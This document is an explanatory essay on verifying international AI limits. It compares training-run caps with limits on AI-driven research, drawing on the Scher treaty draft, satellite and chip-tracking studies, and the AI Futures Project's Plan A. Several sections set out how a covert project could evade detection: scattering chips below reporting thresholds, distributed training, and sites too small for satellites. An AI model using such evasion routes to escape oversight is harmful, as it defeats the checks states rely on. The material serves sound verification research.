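# Why limits on software-only AI acceleration are harder to verify than caps on training runs

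## What the two kinds of limit restrict

States that want to slow the development of artificial intelligence (AI) can adopt two kinds of rule. A training-run cap prohibits developers from using more than a set amount of computation to train a single AI model. A research limit bans or slows work that makes general AI systems more capable, whether people or AI systems do it. The cap applies to an industrial process that occupies large numbers of specialized chips for weeks, while the research limit applies to ideas, code and experiments, some of which need very little hardware. Inspectors would have to look for different things in each case, and much of the debate over whether states could trust an agreement to slow AI is about that difference.

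### Training, inference and experiments

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights. During training, the model processes data while an algorithm repeatedly measures its errors and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce those errors. The size of a training run is the total number of arithmetic operations it takes, measured in FLOP. "Compute" means computing work or capacity, and capacity is often measured in H100-equivalents. One Nvidia H100 chip performs about 10^15 FLOP per second at peak and draws roughly 1 kW, including its share of the server's power. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a limit of 10^24 FLOP per training run. A thousand H100s working at half their peak speed would reach that limit in about 23 days.

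Inference means running a model after training, for instance to answer a question or write a program. Each use takes far less compute than training, but a company can run many thousands of copies at once.

Before developers commit to a large training run, they test changes on smaller models. They might try a new arrangement of the network, a different mix of data or another rule for adjusting the weights. The changes that work contribute to algorithmic progress, meaning improvements in methods or data that let the same compute produce a more capable model.

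A training-run cap applies to each run separately, so a developer can still run thousands of experiments that each stay under the cap. It also does not restrict inference. This omission has become more important because AI systems do research through inference.

### Software-only acceleration

Software-only acceleration is faster AI progress that comes from better algorithms and data while the stock of chips stays fixed, usually because AI systems do the research. They propose changes, write the code and run the experiments, and the results are used to build a better model, which does the next round of research faster. Recursive self-improvement is a broader term for AI improving AI. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has defined it as "AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI."

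By late 2026 this was well under way. In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People at the company still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. According to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, figures that OpenAI released in November showed that its agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help and failed 75% of complex coding tasks related to inference. These figures are compatible with the September announcement, since a system that completes some tasks of several days can still fail half of the shorter ones.

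Anthropic has tried to measure how much of its AI research and development its model Claude does. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, reports that Claude "led" 26% of this work as of August 2026. Claude leads a piece of work when it does most of it under high-level human instructions and supervision. A Chinese-language account by 杨, in *Claude已“主导”Anthropic 26% AI研发工作，3万Agent同时上岗，RSI仍未实现*, adds that the share was under 1% in February, and that Claude was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work and fully autonomous in none of it.

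These are companies' descriptions of themselves. The most detailed outside check comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, which examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff over about eleven weeks. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, reported for the Associated Press that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives METR's range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR confidently ruled out growth in training compute as the reason, and its best guess was that AI's own contribution explained much of the change. It also warned that the speedup might hold only for well-specified tasks, the kind that software can grade.

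Models remain weaker where the work calls for judgment. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues evaluated public models for METR on tasks relevant to AI research. According to a second-hand summary, Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), one task was to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the models' designs useful. The same summary describes the newest models as "borderline above the bar" on such tasks, up from "clearly below the bar" a year before.

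The acceleration becomes clear only when Anthropic's unreleased models are included. Mowshowitz concedes that an observer who looked only at public models could argue that the pace had hardly changed apart from a single jump. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the ground that it could help competitors. METR's measurement of software acceleration, the best to date, therefore depended on access that Anthropic chose to give, and the public can verify only part of it.

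### Effective compute and the erosion of a fixed cap

A simple formula connects the two kinds of limit:

E = A × C

C is physical compute, the FLOP that a training run uses. A is algorithmic efficiency, the capability that each FLOP yields relative to a base year. Their product, E, is effective compute, the FLOP that a developer would have needed in the base year to get the same result. A training-run cap limits C, while a research limit slows the growth of A.

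Scher and colleagues rely on an estimate by Ho and colleagues (2024) that the operations needed to reach a given level of capability fall by a factor of three each year. At that rate, if A is set at 1 in the year a cap of 10^24 FLOP takes effect, a run at the cap has an effective compute of 3 × 10^24 after one year, 9 × 10^24 after two and 27 × 10^24 after three. A legal run can then do what would have taken 27 times as much compute at the start. Similarly, a model that first needed the full 10^24 FLOP needs only about 3.7 × 10^22 three years later. To keep the cap equally strict, the parties would have to cut it to a third of its previous level every year.

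The threefold figure predates the recent speedup. The newest evidence, METR's finding of November 2026, is about capability at one company rather than efficiency, so any conversion is rough. If capability rises linearly with the logarithm of effective compute, and physical compute kept growing at its earlier rate, doubling the pace of capability gains would require efficiency to grow at least ninefold a year, or at least fourfold at the low end of METR's range. Over three years, ninefold annual growth multiplies efficiency by 729, compared with 27 for threefold growth. These assumptions are crude, and gains on gradable tasks may not carry over to other work, but the threefold figure is probably too low for a leading laboratory in late 2026. Efficiency may not keep rising this fast once a cap holds compute down, since both figures come from years when compute was growing quickly.

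This erosion is the main reason why Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute add a research limit to their cap. They call restricting research "controversial and normally a bad idea" but accept it because research can still produce the capability that a cap blocks. Steady progress would shrink the clusters of chips that inspectors have to watch by a factor of three each year, until ordinary consumer computers became dangerous. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor those computers and think it would be wrong to try.

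They also worry about sudden jumps. Ho and colleagues put the gain from the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, at 7.2 times, or about two years of average progress. Steady erosion would give the parties time to lower their thresholds, but a jump of that size could come with little warning. A third concern is that researchers might find a way to build AI without deep learning, the current approach, that needs far less compute. A cap designed for deep learning would then restrict very little.

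### The proposals and their thresholds

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, published in November 2025, includes both kinds of limit. A coalition led by the United States and China would enforce it.

| Activity | Rule in the draft treaty |
|---|---|
| Training run below 10^22 FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| Training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Approval and monitoring; approved methods only |
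| Training run above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| More than 16 H100-equivalents outside a monitored facility | Banned |
| Research that advances general AI toward superintelligence, or that endangers verification | Banned, with no numerical threshold |

The treaty's ceiling is low by the field's standards. Training DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, both released in 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^24 FLOP respectively, so the treaty would prohibit new training runs of that size. People could still use existing models.

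The limit of 16 chips would allow a cluster that cost about $500,000 in 2025. Sixteen H100s at half their peak speed would need about four years to complete a training run of 10^24 FLOP, so an unmonitored cluster of that size looks harmless. But if training became three times as efficient each year, after three years the same cluster could reach the same capability in about eight weeks. On these numbers, the chip limit is safe for long only if the research limit works, because the parties would otherwise have to lower it from 16 chips to less than one to preserve the original margin.

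Most other detailed proposals concentrate on hardware. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares the enforcement measures in eight proposals, including the Scher draft. Seven provide for on-site inspectors, but only two provide for monitoring where AI researchers work, and Scher is the lead author of both. The comparison covers only proposals with detailed enforcement or verification measures, so it is weak evidence of how much support research limits have. It does indicate that little work has gone into ways to check them.

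The limits proposed in 2026 were aimed first at AI research. In an essay of September 12, Amodei urged the industry to improve its models more slowly and wrote that recursive self-improvement "must be pursued very carefully, if at all," as Chan and Huamani report. He also wanted outside evaluators working inside the leading laboratories. The same month Volker Türk, the United Nations human rights chief, urged countries to press companies to immediately limit recursive self-improvement until research has made it safe. *We must pressure AI companies* (Brakel, 2026), written for the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns on AI risk, endorsed Türk's demand and asked states to invest in hardware verification so that a later agreement could include both the United States and China.

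Brakel's statement gives no figure for how much self-improvement is too much, and it is unclear what such a figure would measure. A training cap can be set in FLOP. The closest equivalents for research are measures such as those in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which track how much of the research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents and how the company divides its compute. A treaty could in principle limit how much of the research AI performs, but inspectors and the laboratory would then have to agree on what it means for an AI system to "lead" a piece of work.

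The Scher draft is meant to halt progress before anyone builds AI that could automate AI development. It acknowledges that once such a system exists, governments would have to control inference as well as training, by more invasive means. Figures from Anthropic and OpenAI suggest that AI development is already partly automated, so a treaty signed now would leave in service models that can do much of the research it forbids.

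### What verification has to show

Koopmanschap and Barten divide verification of a compute rule into three tasks. Inspectors must establish that the chips in monitored facilities do only permitted work, that all newly made chips go to such facilities, and that no existing group of chips large enough to break the rule remains hidden. An undiscovered site is tolerable as long as it is too small to break the rule. As efficiency rises, smaller sites become capable of breaking it, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden capacity to be the first part of the system to fail.

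A research limit requires the same two assurances, but about research instead of training runs. At a declared facility, inspectors would have to tell an AI system that is serving customers from one that is designing better training methods, though both are inference on the same chips. Hidden sites matter if they can run useful experiments, and such sites may be far smaller than one that can train a leading model. Scher and colleagues therefore propose using interviews, intelligence gathering and whistleblowers, and they would treat an unfamiliar method in a monitored training run as evidence of forbidden research.

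Inspectors can reveal a secret violation, but they cannot stop a government that expels them and openly starts a large training run. In that case, Scher and colleagues rely on sanctions and, if those fail, on action to disrupt the project. They accept that keeping the world's AI chips could leave little time to respond. If states dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, a defector might need a decade or more to rebuild.

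Late detection is also a bigger problem for limits on software research than for caps on training runs. A large training run takes weeks or months, so inspectors who discover it halfway can still have it stopped. But people who make a discovery about algorithms still know it after inspectors close their project. A state that had secretly collected such discoveries and then left the agreement would start with a higher A, and would apply it to every chip on its territory.

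## The case that training caps can be checked and research limits cannot

The claim that states can verify a training-run cap but not a research limit rests on five premises:

1. A large training run occupies many specialized chips for weeks or months.
2. That many chips need a large power supply and cooling plant, and they come from a supply chain with very few manufacturers.
3. Outsiders can observe the power supply, the cooling plant and the manufacturers.
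4. Researchers can make useful algorithmic advances with few chips.
5. No known method reliably finds a few chips whose owner does not declare them.

If all five are true, a government that signs a training-run cap can expect to learn of a large violation, but one that signs a research limit would mostly have to trust other states to comply.

### Who makes the argument, and with what doubts

Daley (2026) argues in *Proving the Negative* that monitoring training compute is the most straightforward verifiable limit on advanced AI. Data centers and their power sources are visible, and an agreement could require operators to hand over logs of what their chips did. Daley considers a modest bargain in which the United States and China keep developing AI but declare any training run above a set size and accept monitoring of it. Even this would be hard to sustain, because each added assurance may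 expose something of strategic value, and attempts to limit the exposure leave both sides less certain.

Daley's precedent is the 1963 negotiation over a nuclear test ban. The Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven, since seismographs could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake. The treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests, the only category that needed intrusive inspection. An AI treaty could likewise cover large training runs but omit research because the parties could not agree on how to check it.

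*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) states the premises about research most clearly. Aaron Scher, the draft treaty's lead author, relies on Peter Barnett's finding, in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), that about half of the innovations used in two leading models needed less capacity than eight H100s. Scher knows of no method that would reliably find all clusters of that size, and so calls them "effectively undetectable." The paper does not examine the question further.

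Scher also expects secret AI research to be harder to find than past secret weapons programs. Chips and data centers are its only inputs with a notable physical footprint, and it needs relatively few of them. Secret data centers are therefore "the most difficult challenge" for a research limit. They could run experiments as well as the AI systems that think up the experiments and write the code. Today a covert project needs both compute and scarce human experts. Once AI systems can do most of the research, it will need only compute, and investigators will no longer be able to detect it through its hiring.

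Scher catalogs 28 mechanisms that might help states verify research limits and finds reasons for both optimism and pessimism. The paper ends uncertain about how easy verification would be, but does not conclude that it is impossible. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that governments would probably need some restrictions on research if they wanted to hold AI back for more than a few months, and that enforcing and verifying those restrictions "may be challenging." It adds that the difficulty does not depend on anyone cheating, since a government with no secret research program still has to convince the others that it has none.

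### From FLOP to chips and megawatts

The visibility of a training run depends mostly on how many chips it needs:

chips = FLOP ÷ (peak speed × utilization × duration)

Utilization is the share of a chip's peak speed that it achieves in practice. At 40% utilization, one H100 performs about 3.5 × 10^21 FLOP in 100 days. The table applies this figure to runs of different sizes and also gives the time that a single server with eight H100s would need.

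| Training run | H100-equivalents for 100 days | Power | Time on one 8-chip server |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^27 FLOP | 290,000 | 290 MW | 9,900 years |
| 10^26 FLOP | 29,000 | 29 MW | 990 years |
| 10^25 FLOP | 2,900 | 2.9 MW | 99 years |
| 10^24 FLOP | 290 | 0.29 MW | 10 years |

Proposed caps span this whole range. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, four cap training runs. Two set the cap at 10^27 FLOP, one at 10^25, and the Scher draft at 10^24. Exceeding the loosest cap takes a thousand times as many chips as exceeding the strictest.

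The eight-chip server draws about 8 kW. It is useless for training a leading model, but it can complete 10^21 FLOP of experiments in less than four days.

These conversions are sensitive to the assumptions. A developer that trained for a full year would need only 27% as many chips, or about 79,000 for 10^27 FLOP and 79 for 10^24. Algorithmic progress matters more over time. If efficiency triples each year, a capability that requires a 290 MW facility today will require about 11 MW in three years. At the rougher estimate of ninefold a year, it would require less than 4 MW after two years.

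The table also does not show whether the chips have to be in one place, an assumption Rahman (2026) questions in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*. Chips in a modern data center exchange data over links of 400 gigabits per second or more. DiLoCo, a family of methods that compress the updates processors send one another during training, could in theory work over links of less than 100 megabits per second. Rahman models training on scattered groups of chips, each below the Scher draft's reporting threshold of 16 H100-equivalents.

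Scattering the chips does not reduce how many the run needs. Even if the slower links caused no loss, a run of 10^27 FLOP would take more than 18,000 groups of 16 chips, and somebody would have to acquire, house and operate them all. A run of 10^24 FLOP would take about 18 groups. Distributed training therefore threatens a low cap much more than a high one.

### What outsiders can see at each size

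Koopmanschap and Barten's study is the most direct test of whether observers can find the facilities in the table. They ask whether each of their three verification tasks gets harder as the relevant facilities get smaller.

Lowering the threshold would not make it fundamentally harder, in their judgment, to keep declared chips to permitted work, because inspectors monitor every chip individually. Inspectors could use cameras, power and network traffic measurements, and security features on the chips, and they could rerun declared work to confirm that it produces the declared result. If doubts remained, they could cut power to the whole building. A lower threshold would raise costs, since more organizations would own enough chips to break the rules.

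Detecting hidden capacity does get harder quickly. The next table shows what Koopmanschap and Barten report for facilities that nobody has tried to hide.

| Facility (H100-equivalents) | Power | Seen from above | Seen in electricity records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Very large cooling plant | Conspicuous, though some cryptocurrency mines draw more |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers on an unusually small building | Visible, but similar to many factories and other data centers |
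| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers of a common type | Similar to a large hospital, hotel or cold store |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A shipping container with ordinary air conditioning | One of millions of mid-size commercial customers |

Cooling is the main clue because nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat. A facility with 10,000 H100-equivalents fits into about 2,000 square meters but must shed 10 MW of heat. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones, so a row of cooling towers beside a small building stands out. At a tenth of that capacity, cooling towers are no longer economic, and the operator can use the same chillers as a supermarket. At a hundredth, the operator needs only packaged air conditioners, which 43% of American commercial buildings have.

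The best evidence for where satellite detection fails is a classifier that Joshua Clymer built to recognize data centers in satellite images. It identified every site in the sample above 10 MW and missed every smaller one, but there were only four of these, with capacities of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW. The boundary could therefore lie anywhere between about 3 and 10 MW. The result also doesn't show how many warehouses and factories the classifier flagged by mistake, which would matter just as much as missed data centers in a search of a whole country. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their threshold of 10,000 H100-equivalents rests on a single analysis of open sources, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

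Electricity records only partly narrow the search for data centers. Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim estimated in 2023 that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centers above 10 MW, probably an undercount. Inspectors could plausibly visit that many. But the estimate for data centers above 0.1 MW was 10,000 to 30,000, and far more businesses of other kinds have a steady load of that size. Inspectors can use satellites without anyone's permission, but they need access to airspace for surveillance aircraft and the utility's cooperation for electricity records.

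Other researchers give satellites a narrower role. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, rates satellite surveillance as highly feasible within a year but considers it unlikely to distinguish AI data centers from others. Infrared images might help, since AI chips run constantly and keep the building at an even temperature. *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, published by the Federation of American Scientists, concludes that commercial imagery is good for following construction but poorly suited to finding unknown data centers. The report focuses on sites of at least 50 to 100 MW, because smaller ones may occupy existing buildings in cities and lack clear visual signatures.

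According to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch AI, a research organization that maps large data centers, warned that some are too obscure to appear in news reports or databases, and that the many sites below 100 MW could together hold a significant amount of compute. That threshold is ten times the size at which Clymer's classifier began to fail, but the two figures are compatible because recognizing a data center in a picture is easier than knowing which picture to look at. For a search that uses only open sources, the practical lower limit is probably closer to 100 MW than to 10 MW.

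All of this applies to facilities whose owners are not hiding them. Concealment weakens every method of detection, but nobody has measured well by how much. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that a determined state would struggle to hide 100,000 H100-equivalents, but that observers could not rule out hidden facilities of between 10,000 and 100,000. They list concealment among the least investigated parts of their study. Until concealment is better studied, observers can be fairly confident only of detecting the largest runs, those that need several hundred megawatts.

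### Measuring a known site

Observers can learn a good deal about a large facility once they know where it is. Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation as features that distinguish AI data centers in satellite images. Cooling is again the most useful, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* notes that a large site's chillers are hard to hide.

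Huawei's campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest AI data centers in China, is a recent example. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, estimated its capacity for Epoch AI without access to the site. They bought high-resolution satellite images, identified the type, size and number of the cooling units, and calculated how much heat the units could remove. The campus has nearly identical buildings in three zones, but those in the northern zone have so few cooling towers that Cottier and Bye excluded them as unlikely to hold powerful AI chips. The remaining four buildings could support 286 MW of computing equipment.

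Three of the four buildings also appeared to be running in the images. Water vapor hung above one cooling tower, and colored ghost images around the fans of others indicated that the fans were turning. Epoch AI's directory entry for the site, *Huawei Horinger*, gives the three buildings' power as 170 MW, after an allowance for empty racks.

Satellites can't show which chips are inside. Cottier and Bye inferred them from estimates of Huawei's sales, assuming that chips go into service four months after sale. They estimated 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% confidence interval from 36,000 to 141,000. This is about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

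Despite its width, this interval is precise enough for most of the proposed caps. On the earlier assumptions, Horinger could complete a run of about 2.8 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days, with a range from 1.2 to 4.9 × 10^26. The bottom of the range is 12 times a cap of 10^25 FLOP, and the top is about half of a cap of 10^27. The uncertainty would matter only for a cap that fell inside the range.

The type of chip also affects how visible a violation is. Horinger's 170 MW is about 2.1 kW per H100-equivalent, roughly twice the figure for Nvidia's H100. A violation on Huawei's current chips would therefore need about twice the power and cooling of the same violation on H100s. Better chips make a violation less visible. Cottier and Bye rate Nvidia's B200 at 2.5 H100-equivalents, so a run of 10^27 FLOP would take about 116,000 of them.

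The example has two limits. First, Horinger was never secret. Work on the site began with an official ceremony in October 2023, some 20 months before the first building was operating, and Cottier and Bye could draw on company documents and a local government announcement. Their study is evidence that outsiders can measure a site they know about, but it provides little evidence about whether they could have found a hidden one. Second, a building full of chips that serve customers looks the same from above as one in which the chips are training a forbidden model. Epoch AI acknowledged, in remarks quoted by 404 Media, that even a perfect analysis of a data center may not show outsiders who uses it and how much. A treaty body can therefore use satellite images to decide where to send inspectors, but the inspectors would have to establish how the chips are used.

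Images also help check what owners declare. FAS compared pictures of a data center under construction in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, with the developer's press releases. In April 2025 the developer announced that the steel structures were complete, but an image from earlier that month showed unfinished foundations. In Memphis, aerial photographs showed 35 gas turbines at a data center of the AI company xAI, which had permits for 15.

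### Tracking chips instead of buildings

If supply controls keep chips out of hidden buildings, inspectors do not have to find them there. Koopmanschap and Barten regard the supply chain as the strongest point of control because so few companies can make AI chips. ASML is the only manufacturer of the lithography machines needed for the most advanced chips. TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging that joins them to their memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the required kind of memory.

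Under the system Koopmanschap and Barten describe, inspectors would follow each new AI chip from fabrication through testing and packaging to installation in a monitored facility. The parties would by default refuse transfers to anyone outside the system, and they would halt production at any factory that inspectors could not track. Koopmanschap and Barten consider a secret factory for leading AI chips infeasible today. In the worst case, the parties could stop production altogether. If the system worked, a search for hidden facilities would be needed only once, at the start of the agreement, to find the chips that already existed.

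That first search would be difficult. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the company that owned them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China without naming an owner, and the remaining 3.36 million belonged to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of these too, leaving around a million chips unaccounted for, which they treat as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. A million chips about as fast as an H100 would be enough for three simultaneous runs of 10^27 FLOP, or for more than 3,000 runs of 10^24.

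Knowing who owns AI chips does not reveal where they are, either. Epoch AI's directory, which was meant to include only large facilities, covered sites with just 15% of the world's AI chips.

Smuggling gives some idea of how much compute can go missing. The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since 2022. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, smugglers had brought in 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the compute in China. Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026) cites an estimate of more than 450,000 advanced chips for 2024 and 2025 alone.

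These losses are weaker evidence against a treaty than they first appear. Export controls try to stop chips at borders, against the wishes of the country that receives them, and the smuggled chips did not report their location. A treaty that included China could require it to declare those chips, and inspectors would track new ones from the factory. Investigators can also compare trade records after the fact. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports, a gap consistent with large-scale smuggling. But if analysts can estimate the number of smuggled chips only to within a factor of five, inspectors would start without a reliable total to check China's declaration against.

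*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, suggests further checks that would help with the existing stock of chips. Data centers contain many other specialized components, so records from the suppliers of those components could point to undeclared sites. Inspectors could also follow a practice of the International Atomic Energy Agency and examine the design of a declared data center to check for hidden rooms where undeclared chips could run.

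Koopmanschap and Barten assess only whether such measures are technically feasible. They leave aside legal, commercial and sovereignty objections, any of which might block a technically feasible measure. They assume that each government carries out its controls properly, and do not examine how the United States and China would check each other. They also exclude consumer graphics cards, which a register of specialized AI chips would not cover.

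### How low a cap can go

If inspectors had to rely on finding buildings, they could enforce only a fairly high cap. A facility of 10,000 H100-equivalents, about the smallest that satellites reliably recognize, can complete 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days and 1.3 × 10^26 in a year. A violator with a slightly smaller facility could therefore break any cap below about 10^26 FLOP by training for up to a year, with little risk of being detected by satellite. A run of 10^25 FLOP needs 2.9 MW, less than the largest of the sites that Clymer's classifier missed. A run the size of DeepSeek-R1's needs about 1,200 H100-equivalents.

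Searching for buildings cannot find a training run of 10^24 FLOP, because the 290 chips need less than a third of a megawatt and produce no more heat than an ordinary commercial building gives off. A cap this low has to depend on tracking chips, which seems to be why three of the four proposals that set a ceiling also require licenses or monitoring for much smaller amounts of hardware, starting at the equivalent of about 1,000, 100 and 16 H100s.

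How accurate a chip register must be depends on the size of the violation it has to rule out. Suppose there are 20.2 million chips, each about as fast as an H100, and that, in the worst case, a single violator holds every missing chip. To rule out a 100-day training run of 10^27 FLOP, inspectors could lose track of no more than one chip in 70. The limit would be one in 7,000 for a run of 10^25 FLOP and one in 70,000 for 10^24. To rule out a single hidden research server with eight chips, it would be one in 2.5 million. About a million chips are now unaccounted for, or roughly one in 20. That is too many even for the loosest cap, unless satellites would reveal a cluster of that size.

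The difference between the two kinds of limit is thus partly one of scale. States have a good chance of detecting a violation of a 10^27 FLOP cap from outside. To detect a violation of a 10^24 FLOP cap, they would need a nearly complete register of the world's AI chips, which would also rule out most hidden research clusters larger than a few hundred chips. The register would still miss a single server, and inspectors couldn't use it to determine whether the work on a declared chip was forbidden research, because that depends on the content of the work and can't be determined by counting chips or FLOP.

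Algorithmic progress also shrinks the gap between a low cap and a single server. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls this progress the most widely discussed structural threat to rules based on compute. If efficiency triples each year, a capability that takes 290 chips today will take eight in a little over three years. If efficiency grows ninefold each year, the same drop will take less than two years.

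## The case that a hidden software project would lack compute

A research limit could still work despite a few hidden servers if the people running them could not achieve much. On this view, inspectors can miss some small clusters as long as they keep any covert project so short of compute that it falls further behind the open projects each year.

The most detailed version of this argument is in *AI 2040*, published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. *AI 2040* recommends a policy called Plan A, in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to stop racing toward superintelligence, meaning AI that is smarter than people in every way. Each government learns where the other's chips are, companies publish their research, and the two governments raise the permitted level of capability together. In the scenario, superintelligence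 arrives in 2040 instead of about 2030. A supplement considers what happens if a government signs the deal and secretly keeps some chips.

### How many chips a covert project could keep

Under Plan A, the two governments take joint control of the supply of new chips, trace existing ones, and move nearly all of them into data centers that both can audit. Scott Alexander, who wrote a small part of the scenario, reports in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the AI Futures Project expects to trace 98.5% of existing chips. Most are in data centers too large to hide, and most of the others can be found through manufacturers' customer records. Rodriguez and Cox, summarizing a podcast about the plan, similarly write that about 99% of AI compute is in large data centers that their owners could declare.

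One government would be unlikely to hold all of the remaining 1.5%. The supplement therefore estimates, with 80% confidence, that China could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute if it started a year before the deal. This assumes that China diverts chips, the United States enforces the deal, both do this competently, and the United States still gets no "unambiguous evidence" of a violation. The median is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before accounting for the chance of detection. The covert Chinese project in one branch of the scenario has about 500,000.

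Even at the smaller figure, a covert project running on H100s would draw 500 MW, far more than the 286 MW that Huawei's campus at Horinger could support. China would have to scatter the chips, for instance over fifty sites of 10 MW, each close to the limit of what satellites can recognize. If those sites could work together without loss, they could complete about 1.7 × 10^27 FLOP in 100 days, which is above the loosest of the proposed training-run caps. The AI Futures Project's claim is therefore that the open projects would have trained better models, not that a covert project would be too small to train a powerful one.

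### From a share of chips to a delay

The scenario has about 200 million H100-equivalents in the world at the start of 2029, with roughly half of them working on AI research and development. If the covert project spends all its compute on research, its share is:

500,000 ÷ 100,000,000 = 0.5%

The open projects have 200 times as much compute as the covert project. Because the AI Futures Project regards compute as a key driver of progress, it expects a project with such a small share to advance very slowly. In its scenario, the pause takes full effect in early 2030, about a year before an unrestrained race would have produced superintelligence. The covert project reaches superintelligence around 2044, so it takes about 14 years to make the progress that the race would have made in about one.

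This delay is very sensitive to how strongly progress responds to compute. A simple way to see it is to suppose that the pace of progress is proportional to research compute raised to a power α. If α is 1, a project with half the compute moves at half the speed. If α is 0, compute makes no difference. The time that a covert project needs for one year of the open projects' work is then:

years = (open research compute ÷ covert compute)^α

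The table applies this formula, which is an illustration and not the AI Futures Project's own equation, to covert projects of four sizes.

| Covert project (H100-equivalents) | Share of research compute | α = 1 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 (the scenario's branch) | 0.5% | 200 years | 14 years | 3.8 years |
| 1.5 million (the median before detection) | 1.5% | 67 years | 8.2 years | 2.9 years |
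| 3 million (1.5% of all chips) | 3% | 33 years | 5.8 years | 2.4 years |
| 10 million (5% of all chips) | 10% | 10 years | 3.2 years | 1.8 years |

The scenario's 14 years happen to match α = 0.5. Alexander gives a delay "north of a decade" for a project with the full 1.5% of chips, which would require either a stronger dependence on compute or more than a year of remaining work. If α is as low as 0.25, even the smallest of these projects catches up in less than four years, so the shortage of compute gives the parties little protection.

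A long delay also gives investigators more chances to find the project. If they had a 10% chance of finding it in any given year, it would have a 23% chance of staying hidden for 14 years, compared with 66% for four. The AI Futures Project expects that by 2040 new tools, such as lie detectors and ways to audit AI work without exposing secrets, would make both governments very confident that no covert project existed. It thinks investigators would very likely find one of this size even without such tools, but it is less sure of that. In *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, the group calls its modeling of covert projects a best guess and says many of its members had different intuitions.

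### What a covert project can copy

Plan A requires companies to publish their AI research, so researchers on a covert project could read about virtually every new method instead of having to discover it themselves. In the formula E = A × C, the project's algorithmic efficiency (A) would rise along with everyone else's, while its physical compute (C) would stay roughly the same.

In the scenario, the governments accept this leakage and try to limit its effect. Algorithms are hard to contain because they are information. Chips are easier to contain, so the governments steer companies toward improving their models mainly through larger training runs. Suppose the governments agree to let effective compute rise tenfold. If companies do this with ten times as many chips, the covert project gains nothing. If companies instead use published methods that are ten times as efficient, the covert project's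 effective compute also rises tenfold.

A team can copy a new network architecture or a better rule for adjusting the weights straight from a paper. It would struggle to reproduce a huge library of training environments or software designed together with particular hardware, and it would get less out of innovations whose benefit grows with the compute behind them. In the scenario, regulators would steer companies toward advances that are hard to copy.

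Publication is also supposed to slow algorithmic progress by itself, since a company gains less from a discovery that its rivals can read. That effect is probably too weak to rely on. According to a participant in the AI Futures Project's online discussion of the scenario, its co-author Romeo Dean conceded on a podcast that most of the slowing has to come from regulation, "instead of just trusting the transparency to do enough." The argument from scarce compute therefore still depends on a research limit. Hidden violations are easier to tolerate only if companies at declared facilities obey that limit, because any method they publish also reaches the covert project.

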